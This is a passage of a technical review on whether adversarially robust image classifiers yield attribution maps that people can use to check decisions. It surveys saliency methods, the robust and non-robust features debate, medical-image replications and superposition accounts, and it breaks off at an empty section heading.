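# Whether the robust features of classifiers can explain their decisions to people

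## What it would take for a person to check a classifier's explanation

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "bird" or "truck" for a photograph, or "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application. Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, which compute their answers from millions of numerical weights fitted to labelled examples. People can't interpret the weights by reading them, and the classifier gives no reasons for its label. Researchers in explainable AI try to supply those reasons afterwards, often as a picture of the parts of the input that mattered. Adversarial robustness is a separate field that grew out of worries about security. It studies tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an input that can make a classifier give the wrong answer, and training methods that make classifiers less vulnerable to them.

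Research on robustness and interpretability came together when researchers noticed that adversarially trained networks also gave tidier saliency maps, the pictures used to explain a network's decisions. This was unexpected because, as Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) remark in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, the training has no explicit objective that concerns interpretability.

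In a typical case from *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) compared two networks, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. Both correctly labelled the same image "Bird". The researchers then computed an attribution map (also called a saliency map) for each network, which scores every pixel by its importance to the decision. Far fewer pixels had a noticeable score in the second network's map. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found a similar contrast in raw gradients, the simplest kind of map. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of the specially trained networks followed edges and other things a person would notice. Later authors call gradients of the second kind perceptually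 aligned.

Someone deciding whether to rely on the answer "Bird" will probably prefer the tidy map, but it is much less clear that this map helps them check the answer. The two maps also describe different networks, which may have reached the same label for different reasons, so the tidy map is not direct evidence about the network that produced the untidy one.

### Classifiers, gradients and adversarial training

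Formally, a classifier is a function that maps an input vector $x$ (for an image, the brightness values of all its pixels) to one of $C$ labels. The last layer of the network produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} \exp(z_c)}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and its decision boundary is the set of inputs where the prediction switches from one class to another. Training searches for weights $\theta$ with a low average loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, where $L$ is large when the network gives the true label $y$ a low probability.

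One can differentiate a neural network classifier with respect to its input as well as its weights. The input gradient gives, for each pixel, the rate at which a logit (or the loss) would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Attribution methods display this gradient, and attackers use it to decide how to alter an image.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input that an attacker chooses in order to make the classifier err. The change must stay within a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed under a stated norm. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest stay the same. Tsipras and colleagues used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, or four steps on the usual brightness scale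 of 0 to 255, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs.

A linear score shows how changes of this size can have such a large effect. Suppose the score is $w \cdot x$ for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has about 150,000 values, and every weight has size 0.01. An attacker who moves each value by 0.005 in the direction that raises the score adds 0.005 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 7.5 to it. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.02. Deep networks are not linear, but *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reviews evidence that they are approximately linear near a typical input. This partly explains why they withstand heavy random noise but fail under faint, chosen changes.

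Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the main defence, adversarial training, into the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \big[ M(\theta, x, y) \big], \qquad M(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which the labelled examples $(x, y)$ come, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations within the budget, and $M$ is the highest loss that any of them can cause. The inner maximisation is the attack: it looks for the allowed change $\delta$ that hurts the current network most. The outer minimisation is the training, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even so. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the procedure approximates it by projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting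 from the image, or from a random point within the budget, it repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left( x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right) \right)$$

in which $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ brings back to the edge of the budget any change that has gone beyond it. After a set number of steps the procedure updates the weights on the perturbed images, as if they were ordinary training data, and moves on to the next batch.

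A standard model is a network trained only on clean data, and a robust model is one that has gone through adversarial training. Robustness is defined for one set $\mathcal{S}$, and a model that resists attacks under one norm may not resist them under another. It is also a matter of degree. On CIFAR-10, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured 54.3% accuracy under attack for their robust model and 4.8% for the standard one. On clean images, the robust model scored 80.5% and the standard model 90.9%, so a person who relies on the robust model has about twice as many ordinary mistakes to catch.

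Nearly all of this work concerns images. Chalasani and colleagues also trained models on two sets of tabular data, but Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues caution that the geometric findings may not carry over to text or tables. Limiting how much pixel values can change is a rough way to limit what people can see, but it is less clear what counts as a small change to a sentence.

### How attribution methods score an input

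Two attribution methods can rank the same pixels differently for the same network because they may not compute the same thing. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) divides attribution methods into gradient-based methods, which differentiate the network, and perturbation-based methods, which alter the input and record how the output changes.

The plain gradient, or Vanilla Gradient, is the derivative of the score $S_c$ of class $c$ with respect to the input:

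$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Some studies, including that of Tsipras and colleagues, differentiate the loss instead. SmoothGrad reduces the visual noise by adding random noise to many copies of the image, computing the plain gradient for each copy, and averaging the gradients.

Integrated Gradients compares the image $x$ with a baseline $u$, often an all-black image. It averages the gradients along the straight line from one to the other and multiplies the result by the difference between them:

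$$\mathrm{IG}(x; u) = (x - u) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla_x S_c\big(u + t(x-u)\big)\, dt$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Unlike the values of the plain gradient, the pixel scores add up to the difference between the class score of the image and that of the baseline, so each one is a pixel's share of that difference.

Two attribution methods can both be correct and still disagree about which pixel matters more, because they measure different things. Suppose a classifier takes two pixels as input and computes the score $3x_1 + x_2$, and that the first pixel is black ($x_1 = 0$) and the second white ($x_2 = 1$). The plain gradient gives the first pixel three times the attribution of the second, because changing it would affect the score three times as much. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline attributes none of the score to the first pixel and all of it to the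 second, because the white pixel alone accounts for the current score. A person who does not know whether a map shows the effect of changing each pixel or its contribution to the current score can misread the map even when it is computed correctly.

Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale and suits convolutional networks, whose inner layers keep a rough spatial layout of the image. It takes the activation maps of a late layer, weights each one by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. This produces a blurry heat map over regions of the image.

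LIME and SHAP need only the inputs and outputs of the classifier. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a sparse linear model that imitates the classifier in the vicinity of one input, and reports the weights of that linear model as importance scores. For images it usually switches whole patches on and off. SHAP borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. With $N$ as the set of input components and $v(A)$ as the output when the classifier has only the components in $A$, component $i$ receives

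$$\phi_i = \sum_{A \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|A|!\,(|N|-|A|-1)!}{|N|!} \big[ v(A \cup \{i\}) - v(A) \big]$$

This is the average change that adding the component makes, taken over every possible order of adding the components. The average has far too many terms to compute for an image, so practical versions approximate it. One of them, DeepSHAP, is specific to neural networks and uses their internal structure.

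### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model used to reach its decision, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a person, whether or not it is faithful.

An explanation can look convincing even when it doesn't depend on the classifier. For example, an edge detector run on a photograph of a bird traces the beak, the wing and the branch, and many people would accept the outline as the reason for the answer "bird". But the edge detector doesn't use the classifier, so it would draw the same outline if the classifier had answered "truck".

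A noisy map may also be more accurate than a clean one. If a standard model relies in part on a faint pixel pattern that goes with birds in the data but that no person can see, an analyst who smooths the map until a bird appears removes evidence of that pattern. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as a function from the input to a number. They argue that standard models normally rely heavily on features that predict the label well but mean nothing to people. If they are right, methods that clean up a standard model's explanations hide some of what the model uses, and explanations that are both faithful and meaningful to people require training the model differently.

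Adversarial training is the obvious candidate for making a classifier's explanations easier for people to check. It encourages the classifier to rely on robust features rather than non-robust ones. Robust features stay correlated with the true label even under the worst allowed change to the input, while a small, deliberately chosen change can remove or reverse a non-robust feature's correlation with the label.

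The difference between a faithful explanation and a plausible one also matters outside image classification. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, points out that an explanation may hide discrimination by failing to show that a model relies on sensitive attributes. Most readers would be satisfied with an explanation of a loan refusal that lists income and existing debts, even if the model had in fact used the applicant's ethnicity.

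### Four conditions for a useful check

The claim under test is that robust features can carry an explanation that a person can check against the decision. It requires four things, and a failure in any of them is enough to sink it:

1. The model uses the feature in reaching its decision.
2. The explanation reports that use correctly.
3. A person who looks at the explanation recognises the feature.
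4. The person's check would reveal a wrong or badly grounded decision.

A correct answer can also be badly grounded, as when a model labels a bird correctly because of the branch it sits on. The branch is then a spurious feature, which tends to occur with the object but isn't part of it, unlike a core feature such as the beak.

Whether a model uses a feature depends only on the model. The best evidence comes from removing or altering the feature, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing whether the output changes. Researchers can also edit the training data so that only one kind of feature predicts the label, then test what a model learns from it, as Ilyas and colleagues did. Tsipras and colleagues let an attack make far larger changes to an image than were allowed in training, then looked at what appeared in the image. They reasoned that an attack changes the pixels that most influence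 the prediction. The resulting images are suggestive, but someone still has to interpret them.

Removal tests can help show whether an explanation reports the model correctly, but people's opinions of the map cannot, because correctness depends only on the explanation and the model. In ROAD, the removal test that Bhusal and colleagues use, the experimenter removes the highest-scoring pixels first and records how fast accuracy falls. A faster fall counts as greater faithfulness. They also measure stability in two ways, by comparing the maps before and after adding noise that leaves the prediction unchanged, and by measuring how much the map changes relative to the change in the logits. Instability is a warning sign, but stability alone proves little, since a map that was identical for every image would be perfectly stable.

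Whether people recognize a classifier's features has to be tested with human subjects. Early papers mostly printed the gradients and left readers to judge, and in 2020 Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues still described the human-like representations of robust models as unconfirmed. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses a stricter design, comparing 17 robust models with people on the same 1,008 stimuli. Because people do not agree perfectly with one another, the paper compares the models with a noise ceiling, the level of agreement that the reliability of the human answers allows. For binary judgments, this ceiling is between 85.9% and 88.1%. Agreement between models and people is indirect evidence, because a person and a model can give the same answer using different features.

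Attribution maps add another difficulty because they score pixels and don't identify features, which are functions of the input. High scores on a bird's head show where the model is sensitive, but not whether it responds to the shape of the beak, the colour of the feathers or the contrast along the outline. The viewer has to infer that, and may get it wrong.

Testing the last condition requires a study that gives people faulty decisions to catch. Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision how far each map gave them enough information to understand the decision, and how far it led them to trust the classification. Those questions are reasonable for measuring plausibility, but such ratings are not enough here. A map that raises trust in right and wrong answers alike leaves its user worse off, and average trust ratings can't reveal this. A proper test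 mixes correct predictions with wrong ones, includes some correct predictions that rest on spurious features, and compares people who see the explanation with people who see only the image and the label. The comparison group is important because people can often check the label of an everyday photograph without an explanation, just by looking at the image. An explanation can help more when the label is hard to verify by eye, as with a medical scan, or when the label is right but the classifier chose it for bad reasons.

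## Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues claim that standard models rely on features that mean nothing to people. They support this claim with a formal definition of robust and non-robust features and with two kinds of edited training set.

### The robust features model

The definitions assume two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, though they extend to more. A feature $f$ might be, for example, a measure of how furry an image looks. Ilyas and colleagues rescale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, so that multiplying a feature by ten does not make it more useful. For $\rho > 0$, a feature is $\rho$-useful if

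$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

The left-hand side is the feature's average agreement with the label. If it is negative, $-f$ is useful instead.

Robustness adds an adversary. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the set of changes that the perturbation budget allows for the input $x$. For $\gamma > 0$, a useful feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

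A $\gamma$-robustly useful feature must still agree with the label on average, by at least $\gamma$, when an adversary chooses the most damaging allowed change for each input separately. A useful, non-robust feature is $\rho$-useful for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but is not $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma \ge 0$, so under attack it points to the wrong class on average.

A made-up example shows why a network might rely on such a feature. Suppose the brightness of one visible patch averages +0.5 in one class and −0.5 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around each average. Suppose also that 10,000 other pixels follow a faint pattern, which shifts each pixel by only 0.02 towards its class, and that each pixel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging over the pattern reduces the noise to 0.005, so the pattern alone gives the right label almost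 every time, while the patch gives it about 84% of the time. If both features are rescaled to unit variance and the classes are labelled +1 and −1, the average product of feature and label is about 0.97 for the pattern and 0.71 for the patch. An adversary who can change every pixel by up to 0.05 lowers the patch's average only to 0.64, but lowers the pattern's to about −1.46, which is further into the wrong class than that class's own clean average of −0.97.

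In the theory, a classifier is a weighted vote of its features:

$$C(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(b + \sum_{f \in F} w_f \cdot f(x)\Big)$$

In a deep network, the set $F$ corresponds to the activations of the penultimate layer, because the last layer only takes weighted sums of them. Standard training rewards features only for their usefulness. Adversarial training penalises features whose correlation with the label an adversary can reverse.

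These definitions don't refer to people. Researchers choose $\Delta$ so that the allowed changes are hard to see, and they expect the features that survive such changes to be large and visible. This expectation is empirical, because the definitions also allow robust features that people can't recognise and recognisable features that are too fine or faint to be robust.

Ilyas and colleagues also work out what adversarial training does in a simple case, where each class is a Gaussian cloud of points. The clouds have means $\mu_*$ and $-\mu_*$ and share a covariance matrix $\Sigma_*$, which records how much the data vary in each direction. The best standard classifier predicts $\mathrm{sgn}(x^\top \Sigma_*^{-1} \mu_*)$. Because it divides by the variance, it gives a lot of weight to directions in which the data barely vary, even when the class means are close together there. For small budgets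 under the $\ell_2$ norm, and with a slight simplification of the adversary, robust training learns the same means but a different covariance:

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $1/\lambda$ grows with the budget. If $1/\lambda = 0.1$, robust training treats a direction with variance 1 as if its variance were 1.19, which lowers its weight by about a sixth. It treats a direction with variance 0.01 as if its variance were 0.137, which lowers its weight by more than nine-tenths. In this model, robust training therefore reduces the weight of a brittle feature without removing it. Ilyas and colleagues describe the training as a prior over features, and the researchers' choice of norm determines which features that prior favours.

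### A training set without the non-robust features

Nobody can list the features in a set of photographs and cross out the brittle ones, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust model as a filter. Their procedure for CIFAR-10 had four steps:

1. They trained a robust model with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 and took the function $g$ that maps an image to its penultimate-layer activations.
2. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, they drew another training image $x_0$ at random, without regard to $y$.
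3. Starting from $x_0$, they changed the pixels by gradient descent for 1,000 steps to minimise $\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$, so that the resulting image $x_r$ produced nearly the same activations as $x$.
4. They stored $x_r$ with the label $y$.

The starting image $x_0$ is random, so it has no systematic relation to the label $y$. Whatever the robust model ignores should stay roughly as it was in $x_0$, so only the features the robust model uses should predict $y$. As a control, the researchers built a second dataset in the same way, using a standard model instead of the robust one. They then trained new networks on each dataset with standard training and tested them on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images.

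| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, images filtered by the robust model | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, images filtered by the standard model | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

A network trained without adversarial examples thus kept 48.20% accuracy under the weaker attack, compared with 4.49% for a network trained the same way on the original images. Stronger attacks of up to 2,500 steps did not change this result much. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depends on the features in the data as well as on the training method.

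The control images are just as relevant to explanations. They mostly look like the random starting image $x_0$, so a person would usually not give them the label stored with them. Yet a network trained on them labelled 87.68% of normal test photographs correctly. It learned to recognise classes such as birds and trucks largely from changes that a person would overlook.

The filtered images come from a trained network, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that the method is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another. They got the same results with architectures different from the filter's, so the images don't just encode one network's weights. But the new network was much less robust than the filter. Under the weaker attack, it scored 77.33% on its own training images, 62.49% on unseen images filtered in the same way, and about 48% on ordinary test images. The shortfall therefore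 comes partly from overfitting and partly from the difference between filtered and natural images.

### A training set that looks mislabelled

The other construction leaves the visible content in place and gives it the wrong label. For each image $x$ with label $y$, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class $t$ and looked for a nearby image that a standard model would assign to it:

$$x_{adv} = \underset{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L_C(x', t)$$

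They altered CIFAR-10 images using 100 steps of projected gradient descent with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, and stored each altered image with the label $t$. For example, a picture of a dog, altered too slightly for anyone to notice, might be labeled "cat" in the new training set.

They made two versions. In the random-label set, they drew the label $t$ at random, so an image's visible content was almost useless for predicting it. In the shifted-label set, $t$ was always the class that came after the image's original class in the list. Visible content then predicted the label well, but a network that learned this rule would fail on ordinary test images because it would label every dog as the next class.

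Standard networks trained on these sets and tested on normal, correctly labelled CIFAR-10 photographs reached 63.3% accuracy with random labels and 43.7% with shifted labels. Chance is 10%, and training on the original data gives 95.3%. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine kinds of animal, the two figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. These are harder to compare with chance because the groups are very uneven, with dogs accounting for 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes used.

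The shifted-label result is the stronger evidence. A network that relied on visible content would have done worse than chance on the original labels, so this one must have learned something true about the classes from the faint perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues also scored the same network against the shifted labels, and it got only 16.2% right, which supports this reading. They then repeated the construction, this time attacking a robust model. Small perturbations rarely change that model's prediction and should carry little information about $t$. The network trained on these images scored 5.8% on the original labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, which shows that it had learned the wrong rule from the visible content.

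### Why faithful explanations might not be meaningful to people

Ilyas and colleagues conclude from these results that no explanation of a standard model can be both faithful and meaningful to people. The model uses whatever features predict the label, so a faithful explanation has to include the non-robust ones, which people will not understand.

The argument requires that non-robust features exist and that ordinary models rely on them for ordinary decisions. The mislabelled sets show only that a network learns these features when the visible ones are useless or misleading. The evidence for ordinary reliance is indirect. The perturbations came from a standard network trained on normal images, and they changed its predictions, so it must respond to them. But a user can't tell from this how much a particular answer, such as "bird", depended on the beak and how much on a faint pattern. The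 share could vary a great deal from image to image.

The term "human-meaningful" also needs care, because a feature that looks like noise when a researcher isolates it as a perturbation may have a recognisable source in the image. Much of the later debate concerns this possibility.

### The same test on medical images

The problem is more pressing for medical scans, whose labels are hard to verify by eye. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the random-label experiment in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (2026), using five sets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images that includes tissue slides, chest X-rays and ultrasound. For each set, they trained a standard convolutional network and perturbed each training image that it classified correctly towards a random class, keeping the perturbation's $\ell_\infty$ norm within 4/255. They labelled each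 perturbed image with that class, trained a new network on these images and tested it on the unmodified test set. To a specialist, the new training images would look unchanged but wrongly labelled.

The researchers report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class so that a common diagnosis can't dominate the score. The network trained only on non-robust features clearly beat chance on all five datasets. It reached 59.24% on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, where chance is about 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, where chance is 50%.

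Mouton and colleagues also trained robust models to see what happens when a model relies less on such features. They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for giving different outputs on an image and its perturbed copy. They then tested every model on MedMNIST-C, which contains the same test images with noise, blur, changed contrast and other corruptions.

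| Test images | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, clean | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| PathMNIST, corrupted | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST, clean | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| OctMNIST, corrupted | 27.72% | 60.90% |

OctMNIST contains retinal scans. On both sets, the standard model was better on clean images by at least ten points, and the robust model was better on corrupted images by a much wider margin. The robust model also did best on corrupted images in two of the other three sets. The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, where even the network trained only on non-robust features performed well on corrupted images, so non-robust features do not always fail when the images change.

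The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the features. Adversarial training exposes a model to altered images, which may help it handle noise and blur regardless of which features it uses. Mouton and colleagues did not train the standard models on corrupted images, and they note that doing so might shrink the gap. They also tested only one kind of network, on small images (32 by 32 pixels), and used artificial corruptions instead of scans from another hospital.

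The results give physicians a difficult choice between models. The model that is more accurate on scans like those it was trained on gets some of that accuracy from patterns that no radiologist could confirm. The robust model uses fewer of these patterns, but its error rate on clean PathMNIST images is about twice as high. Mouton and colleagues leave open which model clinicians would prefer.

### Objections to the feature account

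In one of several responses to the original experiments that the journal *Distill* published in 2019, Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial perturbations that fool a chosen network but not other networks trained in the same way. A new model trained on these perturbations learned nothing that helped it classify normal images. These perturbations seem to exploit quirks of one network, so they can be called "bugs", the term that Ilyas and colleagues had rejected in their title.

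Ilyas and colleagues accept the example and reply that they never claimed non-robust features were the only cause of adversarial vulnerability. It also helps their case that Nakkiran had to require non-transfer explicitly, since ordinary attacks often transfer to other networks. But his result means that a perturbation that flips the decision shows only that the model is sensitive to it. An analyst needs further evidence before calling it a feature of the class.

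Gabriel Goh raised two other problems, one of which concerns the definition of useful, non-robust features. Suppose a robust feature has an average agreement with the label of 0.5, and it is added to a quantity that is unrelated to the label but that an adversary can move by 1 in either direction. The sum still agrees with the label by 0.5 on clean data, but under attack its agreement falls to −0.5 or lower. The sum therefore meets the definition, although everything it reveals about the class comes from its robust part. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition admits such cases, but answer that their experiments rule them out as the main explanation. An attack on this sum would move only the unrelated part, so a network trained on the mislabelled images would learn nothing about the real classes from it.

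Goh's other objection was that robust features may leak into the random-label set. Pushing an image towards "cat" may add faint visible traces of a cat, and a network could learn from thousands of such traces. He measured the leak and found that it accounted for a small amount of accuracy. The objection doesn't apply to the shifted-label set, because any robust feature there would lead the network away from the correct answer. Mouton and colleagues used only random targets, so a leak could account for some of their medical figures, though probably not for the PathMNIST result, which was far above chance.

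*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li et al., 2023) questions how useful non-robust features are. In methods that learn from images without labels, such as contrastive learning and masked image modelling, non-robust features were of little use, while robust features remained useful. The paper therefore treats non-robust features as shortcuts specific to one style of training. It also reports that encoders trained normally on robustified data were largely non-robust under a strong set of attacks, which weakens the claim that filtering the data is enough for robustness. The first finding matters less for interpretability than the title suggests, because a faithful explanation of a supervised classifier has to include any shortcut the classifier uses, whether or not that shortcut would be useful to another kind of model.

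### Small patterns within recognisable ones

Some non-robust features might also respond to things people can recognise. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) distinguishes features that respond to artefacts of the dataset, unrelated to anything visible, from features that respond to small parts of visible things, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. It describes the second kind as entangled with robust features. A slight change to an image can disrupt the texture of a dog's nose without affecting the dog's shape, so the texture is non-robust even though it is part of the dog.

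To test whether robust and non-robust features are entangled, they trained networks on random-label and shifted-label sets, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, so that the networks should have learned only non-robust features. They then tested the networks on images filtered through robust models, in which only robust features should predict the class. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the network trained on random labels should score at chance, and the one trained on shifted labels should score below chance, because any robust features it had learned would mislead it.

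Both networks scored above chance. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the random-label network scored between 21.4% and 23.4%, depending on how robust the filter was, and the shifted-label network scored between 11.1% and 14.3%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where the stated chance level is about 11%, the shifted-label network scored between 21.8% and 24.4%.

The shifted-label figures matter most, since leakage can't easily produce them, and on CIFAR-10 they are only a few points above chance. The margin on ImageNet is wider, but that test uses the same nine uneven animal groups. A filter trained with a small budget may also let some faint patterns through, which would make the test easier than intended. Springer and colleagues have therefore shown that some entanglement exists, but not that it accounts for most of what a standard network uses.

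The entanglement of robust and non-robust features weakens the conclusion that a model cannot have explanations that are both faithful and meaningful. If a classifier relies on the fine texture of a nose, an attribution map that highlights the nose shows the right location, and a person can confirm that the model used the animal and not the background. But the person may still assume that the model responds to the nose's shape, when it responds to a texture that a slight change could remove.

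### Superposition as a rival account

A different explanation starts inside the network. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, which means that their directions cannot all be at right angles. Let $v_i$ be the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, and $a_i$ its strength for the current input, so that the layer's activation vector is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. Reading feature $j$ back from the layer gives

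$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. On natural inputs most features are absent, so the interference stays small. An adversary can make it large by activating many features slightly. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, and the adversary strengthens each by 0.1, the reading of the target rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. The network then responds as if the target feature were fully present, although nothing in the image corresponds to it.

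Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, is a major cause of adversarial examples, and perhaps the main one. Their causal evidence comes from toy models, small networks that compress 100 artificial features into 20 dimensions and try to reconstruct them. These networks do not classify anything or process images. The researchers controlled superposition by varying sparsity, the share of features absent from a typical input, because a network packs in more features when they rarely occur together. Across 30 models, vulnerability generally rose with the number of features stored per dimension, but it dipped where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced the number of features per dimension.

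The evidence from a real image classifier is weaker. Gorton and Lewis studied versions of ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, that other researchers had trained with different perturbation budgets. Nobody can measure superposition directly in such a network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Attacked images also activated more dictionary entries than clean ones, with averages of 351 and 126 in the last stage. Both results fit the theory, but neither shows that superposition makes the classifier vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition in a real network and observe the effect.

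Gorton and Lewis also interpret the mislabelled training sets differently. On their account, a perturbation that changes a network's label from "dog" to "cat" looks like noise because it activates many unrelated features at once. A new network can learn from such perturbations because each of those features is useful. If this is correct, a standard model's features might be meaningful to people individually but hard to separate. Better decoding tools could then produce explanations that are both faithful and understandable without retraining the model, contrary to what Ilyas and colleagues concluded. But people would still have to recognise the separated features, which Gorton and Lewis did not test.

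Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make a more limited claim: superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. They begin with an artificial task in which a network must name the class with the most evidence after squeezing the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. If $W_e$ is the matrix that maps the input into this layer, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions from which the network reads classes $j$ and $k$, the most effective small change from $j$ to $k$ under the $\ell_2$ norm is

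$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

Attacks found by projected gradient descent closely matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the network stored the classes at right angles, and all 1,000 attacks failed.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers to classify images, with a narrow layer inserted before the output. They tested whether the layout of the class directions in that layer predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the source and the target. In one example, a perturbation that turned a truck into a car also suppressed "horse" and raised "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. The higher correlation came from a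 heavily compressed network that classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly. In networks without the inserted layer, strong weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 as it reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used. How much interference matters in a classifier with normal settings remains unclear.

In the truck example, an analyst might mistake the perturbation for a picture of the model's concept of "car", when it is partly a side effect of how the network arranged "horse" and "ship". Stevinson and colleagues add that the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with those that decide the class. If so, an analyst could not tell whether a visible pattern is robust by studying the images alone.

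The two accounts are more similar than their titles suggest, because Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function of the input, and the function that a network computes already includes any interference. They differ on where the cause lies. The experiment with the filtered training set suggests that it lies in the data, since the same training procedure produced a more robust network when only the images changed. A defender of superposition could reply that the filtered images gave the network fewer features to store, but nobody in this exchange has tested that on image classifiers.

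In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to join the accounts with the toy models of Gorton and Lewis. He proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less superposition. To test this, he multiplied 30 of the 100 artificial features by 6 and called them robust, then multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 features at all four sparsity levels he tried. The standard network kept all 100 at the two highest sparsity levels.

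The match is exact, but the set-up makes it likely. The adversary's budget was a tenth of the average length of the input, or roughly 0.9 at the highest sparsity. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the adversary could overwhelm any of them, and the network lost little by dropping them. These features were also non-robust only in being faint, since the task had no labels for them to predict. Elimadi acknowledges that the idea still needs testing on real networks. If it holds there, a robust model would be easier to interpret partly because it has fewer features, and its explanations would omit features that a standard model uses to reach the same label.

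## Why robust training produces cleaner attribution maps

If a robust model has dropped its weak features, its gradient with respect to them should be close to zero, so they should barely appear in its attribution map. A linear classifier on Gaussian data is simple enough to show this exactly. It also shows that the norm of the perturbation budget determines whether the map becomes sparse, with nearly all its entries zero.

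### A linear classifier worked out by hand

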